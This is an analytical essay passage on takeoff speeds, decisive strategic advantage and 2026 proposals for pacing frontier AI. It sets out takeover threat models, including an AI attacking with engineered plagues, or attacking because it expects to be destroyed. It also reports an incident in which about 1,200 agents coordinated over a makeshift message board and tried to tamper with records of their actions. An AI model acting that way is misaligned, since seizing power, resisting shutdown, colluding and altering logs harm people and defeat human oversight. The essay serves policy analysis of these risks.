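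Other delays come from rules that people could change. During the pandemic, the American drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason was a rule that the agency must announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. A superintelligence couldn't abolish such rules through intelligence alone, but competition between countries might push governments to change them. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if a single country stopped requiring permits for factories and grew as fast as possible, it would soon have most of the world's industry.

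Vinge thought superhuman minds might not need human institutions for long, because they would build their own infrastructure. They would first have to get materials, robots and power stations, all of which people would control at the start. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) distinguishes intelligence from "techne", the wider ability to solve problems with tools and other means. Human techne has improved enormously over history, even though human intelligence has hardly changed. A new superintelligence would begin with the tools we already have. It might quickly invent better ones, but people or machines would still have to make them.

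Kapoor and colleagues also think the obstacles can change, and they want researchers to ask how drug testing could become faster and which institutions need reform. They doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research, since expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote in their first tests. But those tests measured current AI, and a superintelligence would by definition do much better. Their argument about institutions is stronger, because a government can take two years to approve a power line no matter how good the advice it receives.

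### What else each singularity needs

If superintelligence arrives, some kinds of singularity follow directly, while others depend on further conditions:

| What "singularity" means | What it needs besides superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Superhuman minds exist (Vinge) | Nothing |
| People can't predict a superhuman mind's exact decisions | Nothing, where it is much better than they are at the task |
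| People can't predict anything at all about the future | Physics, economics and selection would have to stop being useful guides, which is unlikely |
| Science moves too fast for people to keep up (Clark) | Its owners have to use it for research on a large scale |
| Technology accelerates until life can't go on as before (von Neumann) | Experiments, construction and institutions have to speed up too |
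| People merge with machines (Kurzweil) | The technology has to work, and people have to want it |
| AI designs better AI, over and over (Chalmers) | Returns to research have to stay high, and nobody can stop the process |
| Intelligence goes to infinity (Ord) | Generation times would have to shrink towards zero, which is almost certainly impossible |

A tenfold speed-up would probably be enough for von Neumann's kind of singularity. Superintelligence therefore makes this singularity quite likely if people use it widely and allow physical work to speed up as well. If they keep it to a few laboratories, or if physical work and approvals take up a third of every project, the speed-up could be closer to threefold.

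Explosive economic growth could also begin without superintelligence. The industrial explosion needs only human-level AI and robots with good enough hands. Nordhaus's equations have no variable for intelligence, only for machines that can replace workers. If ten million robots doubled in number every two and a half years, they would outnumber today's 8 billion people in about 24 years. Few people would call these robots a superintelligence if they only laid bricks and drove lorries, though their owners might turn them into one by having enough of them work together on research.

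It is less clear how long such growth could last. In 1998 Bostrom and Vinge agreed that nanotechnology, which would let people build things almost atom by atom, wouldn't cause a singularity without superintelligence. Their reason was that complicated machines would still be too hard to design. Vinge expected progress to level off once the tools became too complex for human designers. An economy of human-level robots might reach the same limit after building many more of the things people already know how to design.

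## What changes if superintelligence arrives gradually?

If superintelligence arrives gradually, people will have more time to notice what goes wrong with AI and correct it, and one company or country will find it harder to pull far ahead of the rest. AI could still become powerful enough to do enormous harm without an intelligence explosion. However, most of the 2026 proposals for slowing AI down assume that the danger will come from AI that builds better AI.

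*Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary, gives Bostrom's ranges as decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. A slow takeoff would give governments time to pass laws, see how those laws work and negotiate treaties. In a moderate takeoff lasting a year or two, they could carry out emergency plans and perhaps rush through a few new rules. If it took only a few days, they could do almost nothing they hadn't prepared in advance.

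### How a small lead grows

Bostrom worried that a fast takeoff could leave a single project in charge of the world. He used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination.

Suppose one developer is six months ahead of its closest rival. The leader is 1.4 times as capable as the rival if ability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. If takeoff lasts only three days, the leader will finish its takeoff months before the rival's begins.

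When growth keeps accelerating, an even shorter lead can be enough. In the earlier example of explosive growth, ability is 1/(1 − t) after t years. A rival one month behind on that curve has 86% of the leader's ability after half a year. When the leader reaches 100, the rival is at 11. As Bostrom warned, a second project could be well into its own takeoff and still lose.

According to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the leading projects in Bostrom's historical examples were a few months to a few years ahead of their closest competitors. Leaks and regulation can shrink such a lead. Grace also points out that AI could outperform all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, if many people controlled copies of it.

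In a guest contribution to the same post, Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread before a small group can use them to dominate the world. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. That would require a 13-year lead if ability doubled every year, but only a 13-month lead if it doubled every month. The leading AI developers now spend far more than a billion dollars. By the same reasoning, a company with a $100 billion budget would need only a hundredfold advantage, or a lead of about seven months if ability doubled monthly.

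### Power without an explosion

In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016), the AI risk researcher Kaj Sotala argues that a hard takeoff would be enough to give an AI a decisive advantage but isn't necessary. An AI needn't be better than people at everything if it is good enough at one kind of attack and people are bad at defending against it. Sotala's example is an AI that devastates society with engineered plagues and is competent enough at logistics and production to take over what remains. Defenders have to stop every attack, so a small edge in one crucial skill might be enough, even if the AI's self-improvement had stalled long before.

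The AI would also have to survive its own attack. If it runs on electricity from power stations that people operate, it would lose power if it killed the operators before it could replace them. Sotala notes that an AI might attack anyway if it thought people were about to destroy it. One reader added that an AI will need human operators less as people automate more of their infrastructure.

AI could also gain power without attacking anyone. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), Sotala describes AI systems making up a growing part of the economy, which gives people increasing reason to hand over control. A catastrophe doesn't require world domination, either. Sotala (2018) introduced the term "major strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to put society at risk of catastrophe. An AI with such an advantage might act too early and fail to take over, but still kill hundreds of millions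 of people.

*Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion* (Alex Mennen, 2017) asks whether AI would first become good enough at building AI to start an explosion or good enough at shaping the world to gain a decisive advantage. Mennen saw no strong reason to expect the first to be easier, since AI couldn't yet program AI well. That argument is weaker now that AI writes most of the code at leading laboratories. Mennen's other argument has held up better. An AI that could build a more intelligent successor might choose not to, because it couldn't be sure the successor would share its preferences.

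Mennen expects that, without an intelligence explosion, an AI that tries to seize power would be only moderately more capable than people. It would be more likely to fail, and people would have a better chance of containing it. It would also gain power more slowly, so several AI systems could overtake humanity without any of them overtaking the others.

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord also expect a slow takeoff to produce several powerful systems, because developers would license copies to customers and competitors would have time to catch up. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think this would probably keep the balance of power closer to the existing one, at least for a while, but they don't claim it would be better overall. People could end up as powerless among several rival systems as under a single one.

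A gradual takeoff doesn't guarantee that several powers will remain. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project could still win, but later added a note saying that the argument contained a big mistake. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* revises the argument and still finds a reasonable chance that one project would win. A company might keep its best ideas secret if it had to do so for only a few months or years. But a company that doesn't sell its innovations gives up income and may fall behind one that does, and spies or departing staff can end the secrecy early.

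*Soft-hard takeoff* quotes Drexler's view that a fast takeoff, if there is one, will probably begin after slower progress has already gone a long way. He finds it extremely implausible that people would face very advanced AI without first having weaker AI that a clever, well-funded group could use to gain a decisive advantage.

### Does it matter if there's an explosion?

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026), the economics writer Noah Smith writes that almost every discussion of AI safety in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion. He increasingly doubts that this is the right discussion.

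Sotala's and Mennen's arguments give good reasons for that doubt. A plague designed by an AI would be just as deadly if human engineers had taken twenty years to build that AI. A government that watched only for an intelligence explosion might relax when none came, while AI slowly became equally dangerous.

Speed still matters, because it determines how much people can learn and correct along the way. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that safety research is hard to direct well while nobody knows what form advanced AI will take. In a slow takeoff, researchers could study something much closer to the real system, which might make their work several times more valuable. Public concern would also have time to spread, and could lead to perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as before.

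The attack on Hugging Face is one failure that people had time to study. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI had given about 1,200 agents security tests to complete in isolation. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with records of their actions. Outside investigators published a report the month after OpenAI disclosed the attack.

Suppose it takes three months to understand a failure like this and fix its cause. If ability doubles every year, AI is 19% more capable by the time the fix is ready, and the fix has a good chance of still working. If ability doubles every month, AI is eight times as capable, and the fix may be useless.

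Faster progress can also favour attack over defence. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could help people design both viruses and vaccines faster, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to patients one at a time. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders may both be able to work at AI speed, so faster progress needn't put defenders further behind.

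Extra time helps only if people use it well. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* concludes that a slow takeoff is more likely to go well but isn't unambiguously safer. People would have to deal with the greatest danger during the economic and social upheavals caused by earlier AI.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend trying to slow the takeoff while aiming today's safety research mainly at a fast one. A fast takeoff would leave little time for new research, so existing work would matter more. They also warn that drawing attention to the power of self-improvement could encourage developers to try it.

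### The plans to pace AI

In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that now has 1,171 signatures. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the option to slow down because each company and country is under intense pressure not to do so alone, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

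The September paper by Chan and colleagues also focuses on AI that automates AI research. According to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, they wrote in a personal capacity. They want governments to find out how far this automation has gone, develop ways to control its pace, and prepare for the effects. For example, governments could make companies report how much of their research AI does, or limit how much AI's abilities may increase within a given period. They could also work with data centres on ways to pause particular AI research jobs. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except a favourite.

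Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies should improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed principles for a law, including one that would make a developer wait before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei proposed a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait. The company also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks.

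The wait resembles the minimum generation time in Ord's model. If work on each new model can't begin until the wait is over, the effect depends heavily on how fast the loop is already running:

| Time needed to build each model | Models a year with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Two months | 6 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
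| Two weeks | 26 | 13 | 4.9 | 3.5 |

Adding a 60-day wait to each generation of models would reduce a pace of two models a year by a quarter, and a pace of 26 a year by four-fifths. However fast AI worked, a developer could complete at most about six generations a year. The wait would therefore slow an intelligence explosion much more than it would slow ordinary progress.

The real effect would probably be smaller than in the table, because the previous model could continue the research during the wait. A developer might also release a series of small improvements, none of which counted as a "much stronger" model, so the effect would depend a lot on how the law defined that term.

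David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The worry is reasonable, because a company as large as Anthropic can afford outside testing and permanent evaluators more easily than a new competitor. But a rule can benefit the company that proposes it and still make AI safer. Lawmakers could reduce the advantage by applying the strictest rules only to the most capable models, though new competitors would still face those rules once their models became as capable.

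In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. This is a good reason to let someone outside the companies make the decisions, but it isn't a reason against slowing down.

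### What would help on the other routes

A rule that made developers wait before using an AI to help build its successor would do much less if people reached superintelligence by scaling up. If human researchers led the work and used older AI tools, the rule might not delay them at all. If the superintelligence were a collective of AI agents, there might not be a successor, because a company could go from 10,000 agents to a million by renting more chips, without training a new model.

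Narayanan, who co-wrote *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, considers fully autonomous self-improvement a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power. He thinks that people can stay in control if they remain involved at enough points in the research, and that full autonomy could end that involvement. Regulating autonomy makes sense as protection against an intelligence explosion, but it would not cover a dangerous model that people had built themselves. A limit on training compute could cover that model but would miss gains from better software.

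| Measure | If AI improves itself | If people scale AI up | If many copies form a collective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on how much AI research AI does | Early warning | Little warning | Little warning |
| A wait before a new model helps build the next | Slows the loop most when it is fastest | Little effect | No effect on adding copies |
| Rules based on training compute | Miss gains from better software | Catch the largest models | Miss copies added after training |
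| Independent tests before a company uses a model internally | Useful if testers can keep up | Useful | Useful if testers also study large groups |
| Oversight of data centres | Could pause AI research | Could reveal large training runs | Could reveal huge numbers of agents |
| Medical countermeasures and emergency plans | Useful if ready in advance | Useful | Useful |

The measures in the last three rows would help on every route, though testers and inspectors would have to look for different things depending on the route. Trying to contain AI may also be worthwhile if there is no intelligence explosion. Mennen considers containment pretty much hopeless after an explosion, but thinks it may be worth finding ways to interrupt one as it begins.

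The research organisation RAND recommends that the United States keep its options open because nobody knows how AI will develop. Its "Freedom of Action" strategy, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, includes better information about the most advanced systems, technology for verifying agreements, and plans for responding to crises. A government can start on all of these without deciding whether to expect an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues warn that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish, so governments that wait to see how AI develops may not have them ready in time.
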